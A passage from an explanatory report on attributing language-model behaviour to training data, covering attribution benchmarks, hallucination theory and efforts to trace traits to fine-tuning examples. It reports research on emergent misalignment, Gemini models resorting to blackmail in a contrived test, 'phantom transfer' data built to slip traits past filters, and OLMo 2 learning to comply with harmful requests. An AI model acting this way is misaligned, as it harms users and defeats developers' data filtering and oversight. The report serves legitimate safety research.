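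In one of Panda and colleagues' examples, f-INE gave a slanted story about Biden's childhood a μ of 2.64, while LESS scored it at 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential examples. Panda and colleagues explain that the scores from batches with and without the story had similar averages, but one set had a long tail of high scores. If the scores followed two equal bell curves, a μ of 2.64 would put their averages 2.64 standard deviations apart. f-INE therefore found this example because the scores did not fit the assumption that justifies using μ. The long tail also came from the batches without the story, which makes it harder to attribute to the story. The ranking was useful here, but the number does not mean that an investigator could notice the story's absence from the finished model 84% of the time, as a true μ of 2.64 would imply.

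Research on privacy audits points to two further limits. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, studied audits that randomly include or exclude many examples in one training run and then guess which ones the model trained on. These audits usually miss effects that appear only in rare runs, such as example B's, and struggle when the effects of several examples are mixed together. In the ten-page Corvane example, the model's answer reveals very little about whether it trained on any one page unless the auditor knows which of the other pages it trained on.

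Panda and colleagues do not compare their one-run values with the μ from repeated retraining. Li and colleagues did 2,550 runs, which suggests that this comparison is feasible for a small model and a few dozen examples.

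## How accurate are the estimates?

Researchers check attribution methods by retraining models on different selections of the data and comparing the results with a method's predictions. They also teach a model new facts and see whether the method finds the documents that contained them.

### Predicting how retrained models behave

The usual score for predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and co-authors introduced in 2023 together with TRAK. To calculate it for the Corvane answer, an engineer would:

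1. Draw random selections of the training data, typically half of it each time.
2. Add up the method's scores for the documents in each selection. The sum predicts how strongly a model trained on that selection would favour "Eiffel".
3. Train several models on each selection, using different seeds, and average their log-odds for "Eiffel".
4. Rank the selections by predicted value and by measured value, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

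The LDS is the average of this correlation over many questions. It is 1 if the two orders always match and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a method puts four selections in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, has by far the best results. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For a small image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it had an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

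In these tests, Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting values and the data order the same in every run, so all of the differences between runs came from the missing data. This puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because they estimate an average over many possible runs and don't account for what is particular to a single run.

Randomly removing 1% of the data also reveals little about a rare falsehood. About 96 of every 100 retrained models would still have all four Corvane pages in their data, so the score would mostly reflect how well the method predicts the effects of other documents. Selecting half the data varies the number of Corvane pages much more, but it also removes half of everything else.

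### How noise lowers the score

When the seeds vary, even a perfect method can't reach an LDS of 1, because the measured values contain noise that no method could predict. Vary and colleagues use a formula from 1904 to calculate the loss:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ / R)

R is the number of models trained on each selection. λ is the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between selections. They estimated λ for an image classifier, for a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The last two columns show the formula's results for a perfect method.

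| Model | λ | Highest possible score, one run per selection | Highest possible score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.45 could therefore come from a nearly perfect method on the image task or a mediocre one on the GPT-2 task. This means scores from different tasks aren't comparable unless someone corrects for the noise.

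To make the correction, the engineer trains at least two models on each selection, calculates the variance of the noise from the differences between models trained on the same data, and subtracts it. With two runs per selection, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score using 2–5 times fewer retrainings. A separate correction reduces the error from using few selections. On the image task, 32 selections with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

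The attribution scores are noisy too, since they depend on which trained model the engineer analyses. Averaging scores from several models reduces the noise, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict from two models how much averaging over a large group would help.

On the GPT-2 task, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.46. Noise would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.96, so it explains little of the shortfall. After correcting for noise, EK-FAC's predictions account for about a quarter of the variation between selections.

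These models are small. The GPT-2 version has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and was fine-tuned on only 4,656 chunks of text. Vary and colleagues still needed 8,000 fine-tuned copies for their full set of reference results. Even 32 selections with two runs each would require 64 complete training runs, and *DATE-LM* describes scaling this kind of test much further as infeasible. The experiments didn't train any language model from scratch, so the scores don't show how well any method predicts the effects of pretraining data.

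### Searching for planted errors

Fact tracing needs far less computation. An experimenter puts known documents into the training data, asks the model about them, and counts how many of those documents an attribution method ranks near the top.

Influence methods did poorly in early tests. In 2022, Akyürek and co-authors found that BM25, an ordinary keyword search, could beat them at finding the sentences that state a fact. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

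Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, found the same for errors. They trained a model to summarise news articles after corrupting some of the example summaries, for instance by changing England to China. Each of the four kinds of swap affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the data. They took five summaries in which the trained model made the same mistake and used each method to search for the corrupted examples. On a scale where 100 means every corrupted example ranks above every clean one, random ordering scored 0.8, TracIn 3.2 and keyword search 12.9.

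Their remedy was to compare the false output with a corrected one:

contrast score = influence on the false output − influence on the corrected output

An article about a football match makes both "England" and "China" more likely in a summary, because either could be the name of a team. Subtracting the effect on the right country from the effect on the wrong one removes this shared effect and leaves whatever favours the wrong one. In the Corvane case, a general history of lighthouses might make both "Eiffel" and the local engineer's name more likely, so it would get a high influence score but a low contrast score.

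Ladhak and colleagues estimated the difference by training one copy of the model on the false summaries and another on the corrected ones for a few steps, then comparing the two copies' losses on every training example. They also trained a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to find errors that the scores alone missed. The complete method scored 93.2, and 96.4 on the swap of London and Belfast. The score on that swap fell to 86.5 without the classifier and to 17.7 without the contrast between false and corrected summaries. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score on the same swap from 2.1 to 86.8, so most of TracIn's failure came from what it was measuring rather than from its use of gradients.

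They also checked the method by retraining, using real errors in summaries of New York Times articles. A model trained on all the data named people who were not in the article at a rate of 18.1%. Removing the 20,000 examples that the contrast method ranked highest cut this to 11.9%, and removing 50,000 cut it to 5.2%, with a small loss in summary quality. Removing the examples that TracIn ranked highest left the rate at 17.2% and 17.9%. However, a simple program that deleted every training summary with an unsupported name cut the rate to 7.1% by removing only 23,000 examples. Where software can recognise an error directly, as it can here, attribution may be unnecessary.

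### From one document per fact to fifty

Benchmarks have ranked the methods differently, and it is hard to tell why because the benchmarks differ in many ways at once. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a test called CATT to vary each property of the data separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so it could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents.

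In the simpler task, each fact concerns an invented function that returns the same value for every input. Both the function's name and the value are tokens that the model had never trained on. Another language model wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in formats such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The test questions use the phrase "The output of", which never appears in these documents.

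Yu and colleagues taught 50 such facts at a time, using between 1 and 50 documents for each. If a fact has N documents, recall is the share of them that rank in a method's top N. Random ranking would give a recall of 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
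| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents rose, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, which is a concern for tracing widely copied rumours. But much of TRAK's drop came from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient, its recall fell only to 0.51.

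Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, while a model with 50 documents per fact trained on each only four times. Some of the decline could therefore come from fewer repetitions rather than more documents.

They then added one distractor for each document, a single line that copies the wording of the test question and ends with the same value but names a different function. Recall dropped to zero for both versions of TRAK and to an average of 0.06 for EK-FAC. Keyword search still averaged 0.96, because the distractors don't contain the name of the function the question asks about.

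In the harder task, the documents give rules for sorting objects. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to one queue and all others go to another. The test questions describe new combinations of properties and use a word that never appears in the documents, such as "valise". EK-FAC did best among the gradient methods, with an average recall of only 0.19. Keyword search again scored 1.00, because the questions and the documents use the same words for the properties.

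Keyword search also required far less computation in the same comparison. It ranked 5,000 documents in a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while the job that produced the scores for EK-FAC and two related methods took 39 hours on a data-centre GPU.

### Why well-learned words count least

The gradient methods failed partly because of the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its cross-entropy loss is −ln p, which changes with p at a rate of −1/p. The negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), change at a rate of −1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1 − p, and the same ratio holds for the gradients:

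gradient of the cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while one with probability 0.2 keeps 80%. In a document the model has learned well, the token that states the fact is likely to be among the most confident predictions. Suppose a Corvane page reads "Eiffel designed the lighthouse on a blustery whim", and the model has learned the claim but not the style. The unexpected word "blustery" could then contribute far more to the page's gradient than the words that make the false claim.

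A document's score also combines all of its tokens, of which there are about 240 on average in the function task. Yu and colleagues found that only a few of these tokens contain useful evidence, and the rest make it harder to detect.

Their fix uses the log-odds gradient for each token and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They illustrate the effect with the simplest gradient method, which multiplies the gradients of the question and the document without using the Hessian. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the method's recall was 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

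Across six methods and three versions of the test, the repair raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. EK-FAC reached 1.00 on the function task, with or without distractors, and 0.55 on the sorting rules. Standard TRAK does not score tokens separately, so it could use only half of the repair and gained almost nothing without distractors. TrackStar improved greatly without distractors but averaged only 0.13 with them.

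Distractors cause trouble partly because they are short. The standard score is an average over tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens, so its one relevant token gets about 20 times as much weight as the same token in a full document. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores of all the tokens instead of averaging them, the simplest method's recall with distractors rose from 0.05 to 0.85.

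An influence function uses the gradient of the loss that the model was trained on. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one would probably change little, so a low score for that document could be a reasonable estimate of the leave-one-out effect, even though it counts as a failure in the test. Using the log-odds gradient instead makes the document easier to find, but the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of removing it, so it is harder to say what the score measures.

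Some evidence suggests that the repaired rankings identify causes, at least for groups of documents. On an older benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained the model eight times and measured the loss of factual accuracy. A larger loss means that the method had chosen more important documents. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the loss from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both parts of the repair increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top ten tokens had little effect here, changing the results by at most six points in either direction.

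An engineer tracing a real falsehood would also have to choose how many tokens to keep. Ten worked well for the functions, but the sorting rules needed more, and outside a benchmark there are no known answers to use for tuning the number. The test models were also damaged. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, three of the fine-tuned versions scored between 19.7% and 33.9%, compared with 49.5% for the original Qwen model. Developers would not normally release a model in that state, and its gradients may not resemble those of an undamaged one.

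### Tests without the easy keywords

Keyword search did well in CATT because the questions and the documents share rare words. The corrupted facts in *DATE-LM* remove much of that overlap. The table gives the share of relevant documents that each method placed in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
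| Similarity of internal states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Product of gradients | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Similarity of gradient directions | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | Not run |

Keyword search ranked last on two of the three models, and no method ranked first on all of them. On the largest model, comparing the directions of gradients did no better than comparing the model's internal states, which requires no gradients.

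*DATE-LM* also tests whether the methods can tell bad examples from good ones that look like them. The test places fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then adds safe examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the refusals lowered the precision of internal-state similarity from 0.99 to 0.59 and that of LESS from 0.63 to 0.37. The precision of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. In the same way, an attribution method could easily confuse a page that debunks the Eiffel story with the pages that spread it, since they would share most of their words and subject matter.

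The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the highest scores for tracing false statements. It uses gradients of the model's internal states instead of its parameters. For each training example and each false answer, it records the internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which changing the state at the start of the answer would make that answer more likely. It joins the two into one list of numbers, then ranks the training examples by how closely their lists match the false answer's.

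In one test, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 900 clean examples and 100 false ones. The false examples either gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium or replaced Canada with Korea. The models then repeated the planted error on 78–87% of related questions. Between 88% and 98% of the method's top 100 results were planted examples, compared with at most 53% for the six other attribution methods. A standard influence function was much more accurate near the top of its list, where 60–98% of the first ten results were planted examples.

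This test is easier than a real investigation because a tenth of the data was false, and all the false examples in each experiment repeated the same substitution. Searching for the word "Korea" might have found most of them, but the comparison didn't include a keyword search. The main results also didn't involve retraining, so they show the method can recognise the planted examples but not that it can estimate how much each one mattered.

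In the *DataDignity* experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Li and colleagues trained nine models on FakeWiki, a collection of encyclopedia articles that they invented and released in May 2026. They compared eleven text-search methods with a ranker they had trained to match answers to documents. For plain questions, the ranker put a supporting document in its top ten for 77% of answers, compared with 56% for the best search method. For indirect questions, which hint at the subject without naming it clearly, the figures were 18% and 12%.

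The ranker learned from answers that covered four-fifths of the articles and whose source documents were already known. Nobody has a list of source documents for the false statements of a model trained on the web. The comparison also didn't include an influence estimator, so it can't show whether a gradient-based one would have done better on the indirect questions.

### A good ranking is not an amount

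A method could get a perfect score on almost any of these tests and still be wrong about the size of every effect. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten, for example, would not change its LDS or its recall. Suppose removing the four Corvane pages would cut the rate of false answers from 62% to 9%. A method that predicted a fall of half a percentage point could still rank those four pages first and get perfect recall.

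The LDS also ranks selections separately for each question, so a high score doesn't show that a method can compare two falsehoods, such as whether the Corvane pages did more damage than a set of pages about a bridge.

Fact-tracing tests are also limited because they count any document that states the fact as correct, regardless of how much it changed the model. In CATT, all 50 documents about a function count equally, although some probably taught the model more than others. For FakeWiki, Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the answer. They also want future systems to report calibrated confidence, so that sources given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. That confidence would still only measure how likely a document is to support an answer, not how much the document changed the model.

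MAGIC's estimates come closest to being calibrated. In the main comparison, Ilyas and Engstrom plotted its predicted losses directly against the measured losses, which were on the same scale, but they had to rescale the earlier methods' predictions before plotting them. The comparison measured loss on test examples after removing a random 1% of the training data, with every other part of training fixed. It didn't measure how often a model makes a false claim. MAGIC's predictions may also be less accurate for pages that an investigator picks for their high scores. Some of those pages will score highly because MAGIC overestimated their effect, so the predicted effect of removing all of them will tend to be too large.

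## Which unwanted behaviours have no small set of bad examples behind them?

In most accuracy tests, someone plants bad documents in the training data, so an attribution method always has something to find. A real false answer may have no small set of bad documents behind it. The model may have guessed, in which case the falsehood didn't come from any document, or the behaviour may come from so many examples that removing a few thousand of them changes nothing.

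### Falsehoods that no document taught

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They prove that pretraining leads to errors like this even if every training document is true.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can sort statements into true and false if someone sets a threshold and counts everything above that probability as true. If the model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it gives them similar probabilities, and will therefore sometimes output the false one:

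rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers / false answers) − miscalibration

For a birthday, there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so the second term is tiny. Miscalibration is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss if there were a gap.

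Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the number of missing facts from the number that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training statements, the proof's correction terms lower that figure by about two percentage points, and any miscalibration lowers it further.

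The limit doesn't apply to a model that admits ignorance, and later training could teach a model to do so. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

Suppose only one page in the training data names the engineer who designed the Corvane lighthouse, no page credits Eiffel, and the model answers "Eiffel" anyway. The pages ranked as contributing most to that answer would probably be accurate pages about iron towers, and it would make no sense to delete them. The answer is wrong because the data contain too few pages about Corvane, and no score for an existing page can measure that shortage.

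*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced the estimate based on facts seen once, but points out that the estimate doesn't explain why models invent article titles. Most real titles probably appear more than once in the training data, so the cause may be something else, such as limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues also treat errors copied from false documents as a separate problem and leave them out of the proof.

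*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on true facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from almost 0% to about 50%. Small language models fine-tuned on invented biographies followed the same trend.

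They then took a random 5% of the biographies and repeated them up to ten times late in training. In one small model, this cut false statements by about 40%. The repeated biographies probably made the model more likely to write about facts it had learned well and less likely to attempt the others; they didn't correct the falsehoods. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition helped. An example can therefore change how often a model makes false statements even if it doesn't mention anything those statements are about.

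Checking whether the training data contain related text may do little to help an auditor recognise guesses. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using models whose 1.3 trillion training tokens are public. They counted how often words and short phrases from each question and answer appeared in the data. For open-ended questions, the phrase counts separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's own log-probabilities separated them more accurately.

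Adding the counts to the log-probabilities raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on another, though results on the second set varied a lot between runs. Very common answers were often wrong, and "Eiffel" is a very common name. Phrase counts also can't show whether any document states the fact, since a page can mention Corvane and lighthouses without naming a designer.

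### Scoring examples for a broad behaviour

Flattery, toxic language and harmful advice pose a different problem, because no single sentence can represent the whole behaviour. An engineer who traces one flattering answer back to the training data may find only examples that share its vocabulary.

One alternative uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The engineer averages the activations for answers that show the behaviour and subtracts the average for answers that don't. The result is a direction, and training examples whose activations point that way get high scores. The engineer can also find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of answer. Neither method needs a gradient for each training example.

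*Concept Influence* puts such a direction inside an influence function:

score = ∇(v · a) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

Here v is the direction, a is the model's activations on a test prompt, and the other two terms are the inverse curvature and the training example's gradient, as before. The score estimates how much the example pushes the activations towards a trait such as "evil" or "flattering", instead of towards one particular answer.

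Concept Influence was tested on four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones, with flaws such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. The highest-scoring examples were removed, the model was retrained, and another model rated how evil the retrained model's answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four. Both methods took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation, while comparing activations with the direction took 57 seconds.

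The fast method roughly approximates the full formula, and it works less well on examples that don't look like the behaviour they cause. When the bad examples were incorrect solutions to maths problems, it sometimes failed to find them at all. It did well on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fast method rated safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

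Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), who found that removing high-influence documents barely reduced toxicity, score single tokens instead in *IF-GUIDE*. Their revised score subtracts a token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, much like the contrast score for news summaries. They select the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the data, starting with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens. They keep the selected tokens in the data but reverse their part of the loss, so training makes them less likely.

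Given 25 attempts at each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of prompts after ordinary training, 36% after a classifier had filtered toxic documents out of the training data, and 6.5% after training with IF-Guide, which trains the model against selected tokens. IF-Guide also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. The fall to 6.5% overstates what the selected tokens contributed, because it measures the effect of training against them rather than leaving them out.

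The simplest tool is an AI judge, another language model that reads each training example and rates how likely it is to encourage the behaviour. This needs no access to the trained model, but the ratings are based only on the example's content and don't measure its actual effect on the model.

### When almost any of the bad examples will do

Fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* examines which examples are responsible, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After this training, about 45% of the model's answers to general test questions were misaligned.

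Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from 12 training runs. The scores therefore reflected real differences between examples, but no fifth of the data was essential. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset.

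Many different groups of examples can cause the behaviour, as with the ten Corvane pages. Reporting only that 300 examples were sufficient would make them look far more important than reporting the effect of deleting them.

The most influential examples also differed from model to model. Scores from different runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. A developer therefore can't rely on scores calculated for another model.

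### Removing the top of the list

Those bad examples were all planted deliberately. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to trace behaviours that arise in ordinary fine-tuning. They took OLMo 3 7B after its middle stage of training, added small tables of weights, and trained those tables on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used for the published model.

They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

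- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

The researchers wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and another model scored the answers. They then ranked all the training examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences and an AI judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For comparison, they removed the same number at random.

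Targeted removal clearly changed only refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the top 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% made little difference. The one apparent success used a probe for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model hardly behaved like an assistant.

Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data, fifty times as much, did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. When Rosser and Lee removed more and more both-sides answers chosen by the judge, the behaviour declined no faster than when they removed examples at random.

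Models trained on only the coding problems or only the reasoning problems still took both sides and leaned liberal. They also used bold text and validated feelings, though less often, but their refusals did not increase. Refusal came back when the training data combined the coding problems with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. This is stronger evidence than removal alone that those examples teach refusal.

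To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest for misalignment:

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
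| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

Filtering with activation differences left more of the bad examples in place than filtering with EK-FAC, yet the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore a poor predictor of how much removing them will reduce misaligned answers.

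The control shows that the tools can find a large, distinctive block of bad data, but it is much easier than the main test. Half of the data was bad, all of it concerned finance, and the number of examples removed matched the number of bad ones. The control is therefore weaker evidence that the tools could find a few hundred subtle examples among 25,000, if such examples existed.

### Taught, elicited or inherited

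Rosser and Lee think most of these behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. Its middle stage of training used 100 billion tokens, including instructions and reasoning similar to the fine-tuning data. On this view, the model had already learned how assistants behave, and fine-tuning on almost any conversation or worked problem made it act like an assistant more consistently.

They tested this by starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in that kind of text. For several behaviours, adding this word made the earlier model's scores match the fine-tuned model's. A gap remained for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings. In another test, they cut off the published model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the earlier model continue them. The earlier model showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validation. This explains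 why refusal was easier to remove, but not why validation was no easier to remove.

If fine-tuning only elicited a behaviour, the causes lie in an earlier stage of training, and searching the fine-tuning data will not find them. The fine-tuning examples do contribute, but mostly because they are all answers from an assistant.

The other possibility Rosser and Lee consider is that fine-tuning does teach the behaviour, but through small effects spread over all the data. Suppose 25,000 examples together raise the log-odds of a behaviour from −3 to 3, and each contributes equally. The behaviour then appears in 95% of answers. Removing any 2,500 examples lowers the log-odds to 2.4, and the behaviour still appears in 92% of answers. Even a perfect attribution method couldn't find a better 2,500 to remove, because no example contributes more than any other.

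Such behaviours could come from the model that wrote the training answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied two odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, changing only which model wrote the answers. Both traits persisted when a larger Gemini model wrote the answers, but not when the team used OLMo's original answers, which came from other companies' models.

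They then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts, and OLMo's for the rest, was enough to produce the confusion about dates. Doing the reverse prevented it. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the confusion barely changed. The same pattern held for blackmail and 540 prompts involving role play.

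As with the Corvane pages, replacing a small set of examples can change the model's behaviour even when removing them has almost no effect. The Google DeepMind team suggests that related behaviour in the remaining answers is enough to produce the trait after the removal. They don't know whether this is because those answers contain milder versions of the trait or because the rest of the data still implies the same kind of assistant.

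Filtering out examples that show visible signs of a trait may not help either. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a way to make data that passes such a filter, called phantom transfer. A model told to adopt a certain trait answers about 52,000 ordinary prompts. A filter removes answers containing telltale words, then another model rates each remaining answer three times for explicit or hidden signs of the trait, and only answers with an average rating of zero are kept. In earlier experiments by Draganov and co-authors, who devised the method, models trained on data filtered this way still acquired the trait.

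For two traits, acting distressed and threatening the user, almost no answers passed the filter when the model could write at length, so the experimenters had to relax it. This suggests that some traits show up in nearly everything a model writes. For the other traits, researchers disagree about whether what gets past the filter is a pattern that no reader could interpret or a slight slant that an expert on the subject would recognise in every answer.

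### How far the result reaches

The OLMo study used a much reduced version of real fine-tuning, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers to the test questions were usable, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% before fine-tuning. Some of the measured change in behaviour may therefore only reflect the model learning to stay on topic. Full fine-tuning on a hundred times as much data might also teach behaviours that this version only draws out of the model.

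The data from the middle stage were another obvious problem, so Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a model that had completed only pretraining. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validation of feelings, but still less well than they had expected. Models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants overall.

The result for bold text is in doubt. Rosser and Lee deleted the formatting marks from the training examples and found that the model used bold in just as many answers. A reader attempted a quick replication and found that removing bold text from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. However, the model in the replication already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, against 29% in the original study. The questions may have differed, and the reader warned that the replication could contain errors.

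The study also provides little evidence about filtering pretraining data, where removal can work well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out an unwanted subject made training 7,000 times less efficient at teaching that subject to a 1.8-billion-parameter model. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, models pretrained on filtered data still did noticeably worse on a test of hazardous biology after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

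The difference is probably that a model can pick up an assistant's manner from coding problems but can't reconstruct detailed knowledge of biology from them. The Corvane claim is more like the biology, since a model is unlikely to learn a specific false statement from text about something else, although it might still guess it. But these filters were designed to remove a whole subject, so their success doesn't show that a few documents were responsible.

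### Preference pairs that taught harmful compliance

Tracing worked much better for a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B picked up by accident during preference training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how the model learned to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Before preference training, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words".

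The researchers collected 150 requests that triggered the change and averaged the difference in activations between the new, harmful answers and the old refusals. They calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused, so training on them directly rewarded the harmful compliance the model later showed.

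They retrained the model after three different changes to the data:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping did more than removal because it trained the model to refuse, although it slightly lowered its score on maths problems. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with an AI judge. The probe gave the largest reduction overall, but the other two methods did better when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs.

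This case had two advantages over the OLMo 3 study. The behaviour was new at that stage of training, and each pair contrasted a good answer with a bad one, which made the relevant difference easy to isolate. Even so, the set was not small, at 30,000 pairs or 8% of the data. Each pair accounted for an average of about 0.002% of the harmful answers.

Tracing the behaviour to particular models that wrote the answers was no easier. Goodfire ranked the 20 models using four methods, and each method gave a different set of four worst models.

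## What would a compliance test based on contribution look like?

China's standard for training data limits unacceptable content to 5% of each source. A test based on contribution would instead measure how much particular documents change the model's answers. This is harder, but closer to the purpose of a rule meant to prevent false outputs.

### Why the share of bad data is the wrong measure

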